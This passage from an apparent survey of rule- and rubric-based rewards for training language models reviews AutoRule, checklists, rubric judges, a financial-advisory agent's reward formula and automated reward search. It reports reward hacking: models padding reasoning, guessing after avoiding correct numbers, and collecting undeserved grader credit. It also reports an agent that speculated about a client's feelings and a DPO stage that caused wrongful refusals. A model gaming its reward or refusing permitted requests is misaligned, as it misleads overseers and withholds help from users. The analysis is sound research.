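| Training | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
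|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | 75.9 | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| Learned reward, settings tuned to limit length | 75.9 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Learned reward with a length penalty | 76.1 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| AutoRule | 77.2 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| AutoRule without the "concise" instruction | 74.6 | 16.5 | 21.6 |
| AutoRule without that instruction or the scaling | 75.7 | 14.5 | 17.8 |

Wang and Xiong report a relative improvement of 28.6% in the length-controlled win rate, from 16.8 to 21.6. But the last two rows suggest that this gain depends on an instruction that was not among the extracted rules. In the main run, this instruction allowed the verifier to answer yes only if the response satisfied the rule *and* did so concisely. A response it judged wordy could therefore fail all 25 rules and lose 10 points. Without this instruction, AutoRule did no better than the best baseline on either UltraFeedback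 or the length-controlled test.

The comparison is otherwise fair to the learned model, because the reward model was the same in every run. To find out what the extracted rules contribute, researchers would also need a run that added only a judgment of conciseness to the learned reward. The two length baselines come close to this, but neither uses a language model to judge whether an answer is concise.

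To test for reward hacking, Wang and Xiong trained for two passes over the data. After step 52, the UltraFeedback win rate fell for plain GRPO and for GRPO with a length penalty. It stayed high for both AutoRule and the baseline with settings tuned to limit length, so rules were not the only way to prevent the decline. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five points ahead. Each measurement used only 128 examples, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

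The verifier was also inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time. Training used the verifier without random sampling, which makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. Checking the rules also raised training time from 4 hours to 15.

A developer can read the 25 rules, delete or reword any of them, and track how often the model satisfies each one during training. But an auditor who read only the rules would miss the instruction to be concise, which is in the verifier's prompt. The rules also don't make the learned part of the reward any less opaque.

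AutoRule also gives every rule the same weight, however well the rule predicts preferences. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (Meng and Mao, 2025) instead searches for rules that reproduce the scores in labeled data, but uses them to improve a judge rather than as a reward for the model being judged.

### Adding only what the reward model misses

Rules and reward models often favor the same answers, so adding their scores can count the same quality twice. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, tried to correct for this. GPT-4o turns each preference pair into a checklist of things the model should consider, and a judge scores the model's reasoning against it. A running average, α, estimates how large the checklist score usually is relative to the learned reward. The bonus is the part that the learned reward does not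 predict:

max(0, checklist score − α × learned reward).

If the checklist score is 0.5, the learned reward is 0.6, and α is 0.5, the bonus is 0.2. Training multiplies this by 0.05, so the bonus mainly separates answers that the reward model scores almost equally.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with and without this bonus, using the same learned reward. The models trained with it won more comparisons than they lost, by an average of 7.67 to 10.92 percentage points. They also beat versions that added the whole checklist score, by 1.67 to 8.83 points. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and on one of the three test sets Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored the bonus for all five models. This is good evidence that written criteria can improve on a strong reward model, though no humans judged the answers.

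An expert can edit a checklist, but each checklist applies to only one prompt. A model could also learn to mention every item without acting on it in the answer, because the checklist grades the reasoning.

### A checklist for every instruction

Checklists can also replace the reward model. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. They first collected answers of varying quality from small models. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

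The same large model scores each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If a short program can check the item exactly, the method averages the program's score of 0 or 100 with the model's score. The weighted average over all items determines which of two answers is better, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The checklist only labels the data, so training does not differentiate it.

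The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs labeled in different ways. Skywork and ArmoRM are public reward models. The first three benchmarks test explicit constraints, and the last two test general requests.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
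| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| The 72B judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| The 72B judge with checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only checklists improved on the starting model in every column, but the paper's title overstates these results. Skywork did better than checklists on both general benchmarks, leading by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks where checklists did better measure whether answers meet listed requirements, much as the training score did. The IFEval column uses lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, checklists raised the result by only 0.1 points, although Skywork lowered it by 4.5.

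The comparison between the last two rows best shows what the checklist adds, because the judge, its prompt and the number of samples were nearly the same. Without a checklist, the judge's labels made the model worse on all five benchmarks. The comparison with the reward models is less even, because they were much smaller than the judge and the researchers used them off the shelf, without training them on these conversations.

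Checklists were also worse than the reward models at predicting recorded preferences. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of this ability, they picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method does not replace safety training.

In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then had every checklist require that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone. As in AutoRule, people had to supplement the generated criteria with a general requirement of their own.

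A user can see which checklist item an answer failed and change the item or its weight. But the change affects the model only after someone rescores the answers and repeats the training. Scoring the whole dataset took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five samples per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time by more than half and preserved much of the benefit.

### Changing only the reward

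In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned reward model with a judge that follows a written guide on how to choose criteria. They kept the starting model, the training data and the other reinforcement learning settings the same. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria about them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average. If one answer is better by 1 on a criterion with weight 3 and worse by 2 on a criterion with weight 1, its score is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25. During training, the judge compares each answer with one chosen at random from the same group, and programs check requirements such as length.

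The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with the learned reward model and 71.3 with the written criteria. Nearly three quarters of this gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, the score fell by one point. When the judge scored answers separately instead of in pairs, the average was 69.4, so much of the benefit came from direct comparison rather than from the written criteria alone.

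The judge in this experiment had 235 billion parameters, which may also have helped. To control for size, Jia and colleagues compared an untrained Qwen3-8B judge using their guide with a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs. They measured judging accuracy, not the quality of models trained with either one. The judge averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks and the reward model 77.6%, but each scored higher on two.

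The guide also depends on human preferences. An automatic search revised it repeatedly to improve its agreement with about 2,000 human-labeled pairs. With the 235-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% to 90.7%. People can still read and change the guide. For particular subjects, experts review the judge's errors and approve edits to the guide, which apply from the next judgment without retraining the judge.

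## Tool-use and compliance rules in a financial advisory agent

An assistant for financial advisers can fail by calling a tool that doesn't exist, skipping a lookup it needs, entering the wrong date, or promising a return in violation of regulations. A program can check for most of these failures. The hard part is combining the checks into one number, because the formula determines which failures a model can offset by doing well on other checks.

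*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) presents such a formula for an assistant that more than 80 investment advisers use. The assistant runs on Qwen3-14B. It reasons, calls one of 20 tools (one returns a client's holdings), reads the result, and repeats until it can answer. Its training had three stages: imitation of 4,200 example runs, GRPO with the rule score, and DPO on compliance officers' choices. In the GRPO stage, the model attempted each query eight times in a sandbox, a copy of the firm's systems with anonymized data. Training uses the score's value but not its gradient, so the score is "differentiable" only in the loose sense of being graded.

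### Four rules in one sum

The reward for a run is

R = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance.

- *Format* is 1 if a program can read the output, the tool names are spelled correctly and the reasoning is present, and 0 otherwise.
- *Correctness* is the product name × coverage × parameters. The name factor is 0 if the run calls any tool that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the required tools that the run called. The parameter factor is the accuracy of the inputs, which the sandbox measures on a scale from 0 to 1.
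- *Efficiency* is max(0, 1 − extra steps / steps in the best run). If the best run takes two steps, a run with three gets 0.5 and a run with four gets 0.
- *Compliance* is −10 if the run breaks a regulation, and 0 otherwise. Text patterns catch plain violations such as guaranteed returns and recommendations of individual stocks. A small trained classifier looks for subtler ones, such as implied forecasts, so an auditor can read only part of this rule.

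A perfect run scores 3, and the same run with a violation scores −7. Compliant runs score at least 0, so they always rank above runs with a violation.

Liu wants compliance to matter more than correctness, and correctness more than efficiency, but summing the scores guarantees only the first priority. A fully correct run with twice the necessary steps scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the same as a run that calls two irrelevant tools instead of the two it needs (1 + 0 + 1 = 2). Liu also describes format as a gate that stops any badly formatted run, but under the published formula a run that lacks only its reasoning could still score 2 points from the other parts.

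### What multiplying changes

Suppose a run calls both required tools with 90% of the inputs right, but also calls a tool that doesn't exist. Its correctness is the product of three factors, 0 × 1 × 0.9 = 0, whereas their average would be 0.63. Liu calls this a veto, because one factor of 0 makes the whole product 0. A run that calls only real tools but none of the required ones also gets 0, because its coverage is 0.

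*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) scores tool names, parameter names and parameter values separately, then adds the scores. Liu overlooks this work in writing that earlier reinforcement learning for tool use relied on pass-or-fail rewards. But adding the scores can rank a call to the wrong tool above a call to the right one. For example, if a task needs a fund lookup with two parameters, a run that calls a stock lookup with the right parameter names and values earns 3 of 4 possible points, which *ToolRL*'s formula converts to 1.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. A run that calls the fund lookup but gets both values wrong earns 2 of 4 points, which converts to 0.

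Liu compared the two ways of combining the correctness factors on 500 queries from the firm. All figures are percentages, and the error rate is for tool calls. A dash means Liu gives no figure.

| System | Tool errors | Tasks completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (a chain of separate models) | 38 | 62 | 12.0 |
| Imitation only | 38 | 68 | 10.5 |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 21 | 82 | 6.5 |
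| GRPO, four parts, correctness added | 22 | 80 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, four parts, correctness multiplied | 15 | 88 | – |
| The same without efficiency | 17 | 85 | – |
| The same without the compliance penalty | 15 | 87 | – |
| Correctness multiplied, then DPO | 14 | 91 | 0.8 |

The version that added the factors did no better than a plain pass-or-fail reward, so the extra detail helped only when the factors were multiplied. On 500 queries, sampling error alone would rarely produce a seven-point gap. But Liu gives only one figure for each version, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The queries are also private, so nobody outside the firm can check the results.

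A test on public data gave a similar result. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a gated sum instead of a product. The right tool name earns 0.4 points, the right parameter names add 0.3, and the right values add another 0.3, but each level counts only if the earlier ones are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward, with the additive *ToolRL* reward and with a pass-or-fail reward. Accuracy on API-Bank, a public test of tool use, was 72.2% with the gated reward, 65.3% with the *ToolRL* reward and 64.8% with the pass-or-fail reward. These runs also used a method that picks training examples of suitable difficulty. Without it, the figures were 66.7%, 64.3% and 60.5%, so the gated reward's lead over the *ToolRL* reward shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.4.

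The product gives 0 to a run that picks the right tool but gets every input value wrong, the same as to a run that picks the wrong tool. The gated sum gives the first run 0.7 if its parameter names are right, so training still rewards choosing the right tool.

Computing correctness as a product also makes it vulnerable to a broken checker. Liu reports that after someone renamed a data field in the firm's systems, the sandbox scored every run's parameters as 0 for two days. Every correctness score would therefore have been 0, and any training in those two days would have rewarded only format, brevity and compliance.

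The advantage of multiplying scores over adding or averaging them depends on the task. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that take images as input, multiplying three scores gave 49.4 on a visual mathematics test, compared with 46.1 for averaging them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a correctness check with a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the trained model's outputs from human ones. Adding or multiplying the two made little difference for fixing bugs. On another programming task, where the correctness check was easy to cheat, the sum still rewarded cheating that the discriminator had detected, while the product gave it no reward. *SCOPE-RL* scores reasoning by multiplying factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with a certain fault and λ is less than 1, so no single fault can reduce the reward to zero.

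Multiplying the factors makes most sense when one is a precondition for another, as choosing the right tool is for supplying the right inputs. It also requires a model that already succeeds fairly often, because otherwise nearly every product is 0. In Liu's case, the imitation stage had raised the share of runs with a correctness above 0 to 45% by the time GRPO began, and the share then rose to 78%.

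### When the penalty drowns out the other rules

A penalty of −10 is meant to put compliance first, but under GRPO it also shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages. One violator makes the group's standard deviation large, and GRPO divides by that standard deviation when it computes advantages.

The table gives the advantages of four runs at a task that needs two tools. Each run takes two steps and uses the right format. The first is perfect. The second calls one required tool and one irrelevant one, so its correctness is 0.5. The third calls two irrelevant tools. The fourth does everything right except that it guarantees the client a return.

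| Run | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the violator is left out | Advantage with separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3 | +0.70 | +1.22 | +2.06 |
| One required tool | 2.5 | +0.58 | 0 | +0.85 |
| No required tool | 2 | +0.45 | −1.22 | −0.35 |
| Perfect, with a violation | −7 | −1.73 | – | −2.56 |

Training reinforces the run that called no required tool almost two thirds as strongly as the perfect run, because the group also includes the violating run. If the violating run were removed, training would discourage the run that called no required tool as strongly as it reinforces the perfect one.

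A larger penalty makes this worse without discouraging violations more. At −20, the violator's advantage is still −1.73, while the other three move closer together, to +0.64, +0.58 and +0.52. This fits Liu's finding that a penalty of 20 brought no further gain. Liu also found a penalty of 5 too weak, which is harder to explain because the other parts of the reward add up to at most 3, so 5 is enough to rank every violator last. In this group, it would give the violator an advantage of −1.70, nearly the same as a penalty of 20 does.

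The harm from this depends on how often violations occur. Liu reports that the checker flagged fewer than 3% of runs after the first 1,000 training steps. If violations were independent, at most about 22% of groups of eight would contain at least one. Violations probably cluster on sensitive questions, which would affect fewer groups, but those would be the groups where the model most needs to learn to give a useful answer within the rules.

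Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze this problem and propose scaling each part of the reward separately before combining them. By their formula, after division by the shared standard deviation, the penalty in the example has an effective weight of 1.05 and the quality of the work only 0.10.

The last column of the table shows the result of their remedy, which standardizes the points for the work and the violations separately and gives violations twice the weight. Training now discourages the violator most strongly, and also discourages the run that called no required tool. With equal weights, the violator would come out slightly ahead of that run (−0.83 against −0.93). In the method used by Girgis and colleagues, a developer sets a maximum violation rate instead of fixing the weights by hand. The method raises the weight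 of a rule while the model exceeds its limit and lowers it again afterward. In a simple grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, this kept models closer to the limits without making them worse at the task. They did not test it on financial advice.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also scale each reward separately in *GDPO*, and they tested the method on tool calls. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8% with separate scaling, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. A simpler change, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, resulted in 0% of outputs being correctly formatted.

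The same study is relevant to Liu's efficiency score, which rewards short runs even when they are useless. In mathematics training, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that models quickly learned to keep answers short, sacrificing accuracy, and that moderately lowering the weight of the length reward hardly helped. Giving that reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate scaling, this raised a model's accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A similar condition in the financial assistant would cut the reward for the run that called no required tool from 2 to 1.

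### What the explicit rule missed

The explicit penalty seems to have done little to improve compliance. The GRPO version with added correctness included the −10 penalty and broke the rules on 6.2% of queries. The pass-or-fail version, which treats a violation like any other failure, broke them on 6.5%. Liu writes that removing the penalty from the multiplied version raised violations but doesn't say by how much.

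The largest single drop, from about 6% to 0.8%, came with the DPO stage. Two compliance officers compared the model's answers to 2,500 sensitive queries, and a third settled their disagreements, which produced 2,038 preference pairs. Training on these pairs at first made the model wrongly refuse 8% of the time. Adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one, and doubling DPO's drift penalty β, reduced wrongful refusals to 1.5%.

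In one example of what the officers caught, an adviser asked whether a client's account had any large recent redemptions. After GRPO, the model correctly reported a $500,000 withdrawal, but added that the client might be "losing confidence in the market" and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed the checker because it guaranteed no return and recommended no stock. Liu considers it non-compliant because nothing in the data supported the claim about the client's feelings and the advice encourages the adviser to influence her improperly. After DPO, the model reported only the redemption and the period in which it happened.

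Someone could now write a rule against guessing at clients' feelings, but only because an officer noticed the problem. The officers agreed on only 84% of the pairs before arbitration, so the boundary is partly unclear. Learning it from preferences also leaves auditors without a written rule to read. Liu's experiments don't replace the four rules with a learned reward model, so they show that preferences can add to rules but not which would do better alone.

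### Before and after deployment

Liu's main finding is that task completion rose from 62% to 91% and violations fell from 12% to 0.8% over three months of use. The same numbers appear in the table of results on the 500 test queries, so they may not describe live use. Liu lists other measures as production data. For example, the share of queries that advisers had to retry by hand fell from 28% to 9%, and the average consultation time fell from 12 minutes to 7.

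Both sets of figures compare the new system with the old one, and the reward was only one of many changes. The old system passed each query through separate models that classified it, extracted details and chose a tool, and it could not recover from a mistake. The new system uses a single model that sees the results of its calls, has tools that combine several lookups, and continually receives corrected failures as new training data. Replacing the architecture and training the model to imitate examples already raised completion from 62% to 68%. No group of advisers kept using the old system during the same months for comparison.

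The violation rate is also uncertain, because 0.8% of 500 queries is only four violations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. Even at 0.8%, 1,200 queries a day would produce about ten non-compliant answers.

### Training a model to write the formula

Liu chose the formula by hand. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to choose it. This model, the *proposer*, has half a billion parameters and writes arithmetic expressions over *primitives*, ready-made checks such as "the task succeeded" or "the answer is in a box". Each expression serves as the reward for training a separate model. That model's success rate on validation tasks, which it did not train on, is the proposer's reward. The proposer usually writes eight expressions at a time, and GRPO makes the more successful ones more likely.

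The proposer in this method, called DERL, learns by the ordinary policy gradient, so the only derivative is with respect to the proposer's own weights. The original abstract describes the method as "differentiable in meta-optimization". In the revised version, *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng and colleagues explain that they compute no derivative of the validation score with respect to the formula or the model trained on it. They also dropped "differentiable" from the title.

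They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, on ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of school science, and on mathematics problems. The first two columns of results cover types of task absent from training. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Reward | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7 | 10.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all primitives | 30.5 | 18.0 | 55.8 |
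| RLVMR (hand-designed reward for steps) | 56.3 | 26.5 | – |
| DERL, one formula | 65.0 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 76.4 | 31.3 | 60.2 |

The gains are large for the household tasks and small for mathematics, where checking the answer already gives a reliable reward. Cheng and colleagues left out a comparison with a learned reward model because a program can check success in these tasks.

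Two alternatives received the same number of trials as the trained proposer on school mathematics problems, to test whether training the proposer matters. The final model solved 79.2% of the problems with the trained proposer's formula, 77.2% when GPT-4o proposed formulas after reading earlier scores, and 76.5% with random search. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. The search for a single formula took between 40 and 128 training runs, which is a lot of training for a gain of a few percentage points.

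Much of what the proposer learns is to avoid broken formulas. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in three rounds, but the best formula's score barely changed, from 0.895 in the first batch to 0.898 in the fourth. The proposer wrote the same formula three times in the fourth batch, and its scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.893, so differences between working formulas can easily be noise.

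Anyone can read the resulting formulas, but they may be hard to justify. One of them is

g1 + g2 × g3 / 2 − g4 / 3,

where g1 is 1 if the task succeeded, and g2, g3 and g4 are the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the run. A successful run with perfect steps throughout gets 1 + 0.5 − 0.33 = 1.17. A successful run that scores 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three parts gets 1.25, so the formula prefers a run with poor steps at the end. An expert would probably object to this, whatever its validation score.

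The share of the proposer's formulas that were long products of primitives also fell during training. Cheng and colleagues class these products as unstable because one factor near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. This doesn't contradict Liu's result, because Liu's factors depend on one another, whereas the first and last thirds of a household task still have value when the middle third goes poorly.

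### Searching over reward programs

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write whole reward functions in Python. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, wrote ten in each of five rounds, given the rankings of earlier ones. The researchers added each function to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers, then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the total for 500 steps. The search itself is not differentiable, because Kimi K2's weights never change and it receives the rankings only as text. The whole search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

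With the three fixed rewards alone, the model answered 43.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems correctly. The best single addition raised this to 64.9%, and the best combination of five raised it to 66.0%. The paper reports these results mainly as F1 scores of 0.609, 0.787 and 0.795. Under its definitions, F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, so F1 adds no information beyond accuracy.

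Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used to report results, which makes the best scores somewhat too high. This alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points, but formatting could explain part of it. The scoring counted answers outside the required tags as wrong. When the researchers accepted answers anywhere in the text, the score for one combination of three rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the best combination. They don't report a score under this looser rule for the fixed rewards alone.

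They also tried five rewards drawn at random from the 50, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. They conclude that the gain comes from ranked feedback rather than from having more rewards. But they made only one draw, and it included a reward that had produced only 3.0% accuracy by itself, so the result mainly shows that one bad reward can spoil the combined reward.

Sensible-looking rules can backfire. One function subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from giving the answer away too early. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guessed, and its accuracy was 5.5%. The function in the random draw gave a bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model almost stopped reasoning and wrote arbitrary numbers. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute such collapses to penalties that ignore correctness. But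 this bonus required a correct answer, so making a brevity reward depend on correctness does not always prevent a collapse.

The most successful reward function gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of content, so padding would be an obvious way to exploit it. Ahmadi and colleagues found that correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5 on average) and more arithmetic per line. This is evidence against simple padding but doesn't rule out subtler forms.

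Automatic search can only optimize what its validation score measures. In Liu's experiments, removing the compliance penalty lowered task completion from 88% to 87%, so a search that ranked formulas by completion would have gained almost nothing by keeping the penalty. A firm that used automatic search would therefore have to include violations in the score, and it would again need officers to recognize the violations that its checker misses.

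## Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

The facts and warnings that belong in a good medical answer depend on the question, whereas a compliance rule can apply to every client. Researchers therefore use a *rubric* for each question, a list of weighted criteria like the checklists for chat instructions. A grader (usually an LLM judge) marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total is the reward. OpenAI's safety rewards, by contrast, drew on one fixed set of propositions.

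Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer, but they can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima et al., 2026) points out that the optimizer receives only the final number, not a separate gradient for each criterion, so the score is again "differentiable" only in the sense that it is graded rather than all-or-nothing.

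### One question and four criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid, a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

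The table grades three invented answers on four of the rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights. Answer A covers all four criteria. Answer B does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Answer C recommends 150 mEq and warns against rapid overcorrection, but it doesn't show the calculation or explain why the dose is only a partial correction.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
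|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Fails to mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.33** | **0.40** |

A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. If g_i is 1 when criterion i holds and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

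R = [Σ_{w_i > 0} w_i g_i + Σ_{w_i < 0} |w_i| (1 − g_i)] / Σ |w_i|.

Answer C gets 5 points for the dose and 1 for avoiding the fault, so its score is 6/15 = 0.40. Answer B would give the patient five times the recommended dose, yet it scores almost as well. A doctor can see the reason in the table and raise the weight of the dose criterion. However, no criterion would lower the score of an answer that met all four requirements but also invented a drug allergy.

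HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the total positive points available. Answer B would then score (5 − 1)/14 = 0.29. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor. GRPO removes both, so the choice of formula changes the reported score but not the training.

Negative criteria are easy to score backwards. In Gunjal and colleagues' science example, a criterion weighted −1 requires that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake, so it describes good behavior, whereas the medical criterion with the same weight describes a fault. In their experiments, they gave such criteria positive weights and meant to phrase them all as good behavior. Whether meeting such a criterion adds or subtracts points, a grader that read both examples literally would score one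 of them wrong.

Splitting a grade into several judgments can also reduce noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total is the variance of one judgment times Σw_i² / (Σ|w_i|)². For weights of 5, 5, 4 and 1, the factor is 67/225, or about 0.30. Errors that all favor the same kind of answer don't cancel out.

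### Rubrics against an overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Qwen2.5-7B then trained with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried three ways of producing the reward:

- *Explicit aggregation*: the grader judges each criterion separately, and a program computes the weighted average.
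- *Implicit aggregation*: the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10.
- *A predefined rubric*: every prompt gets the same general criteria, such as being concise.

Implicit aggregation worked best overall. Compared with a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA result is useful because those questions have an answer key, while HealthBench scores are based on rubrics. The predefined rubric did worse than rubrics written for specific questions.

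Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a prompted LLM judge, not with a reward model trained on human preferences, so their results don't show whether rubrics would beat such a model. The rubrics' advantage was much smaller when the judge had a reference answer. In another experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
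|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall grade | 23.9 |
| Overall grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer gave about two thirds of the improvement over the plain grade that the best rubric gave. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than this baseline, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The table does suggest that a model with a good reference answer can write rubrics about as useful as those written by humans.

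Weighting the criteria did not improve the score, which rose from 37.2% to 38.8% when the importance labels were left out. Leaving out the criteria about faults made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because models are poor at anticipating serious mistakes. Confusing wording, as in the two examples, could be another reason.

Implicit aggregation also loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive. An auditor can recompute an explicit score from the verdicts, but can't tell how much each criterion contributed to a single grade of 7. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice between explicit and implicit aggregation to practitioners.

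In science, Bhattarai and colleagues generated rubrics from about 100,000 technical documents. The grader saw the relevant passage, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer without it. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions and improved on four outside reasoning tests. The researchers compared it only with the original model and a supervised version, so the results don't show how rubrics compare with other rewards.

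### When the grader gives undeserved credit

A rising rubric score can mislead if the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, measures both problems.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

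Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 4 and 1, and all three members reject only the one with weight 4, the rate is 40%.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
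|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

This rate could rise without any new exploitation, because grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining new credits as real improvements run out. But with the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off, so the model was also collecting more undeserved credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem is probably not limited to small models.

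On HealthBench, the score of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but its figures give 19%. With the strong grader, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Both models finished well above their starting point, so the weak grader's errors reversed only part of the improvement.

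The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 undeserved credits, and found three types of error:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The criterion requires several things and the answer contains only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, an answer might state the formula without applying it.
- *Treating implied content as stated* (34.6%). A grader might credit Answer C with explaining the partial correction because it recommends a low dose and gives a warning. This would raise its score from 0.40 to 0.67.
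- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The answer is on the right topic but lacks the specific claim, as when it recommends "a cautious dose" instead of 150 mEq.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. These errors involve plausible medical prose, so a reader could easily miss them, unlike the single symbols and gibberish that the hacked mathematics verifiers accepted.

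### When the rubric leaves something out

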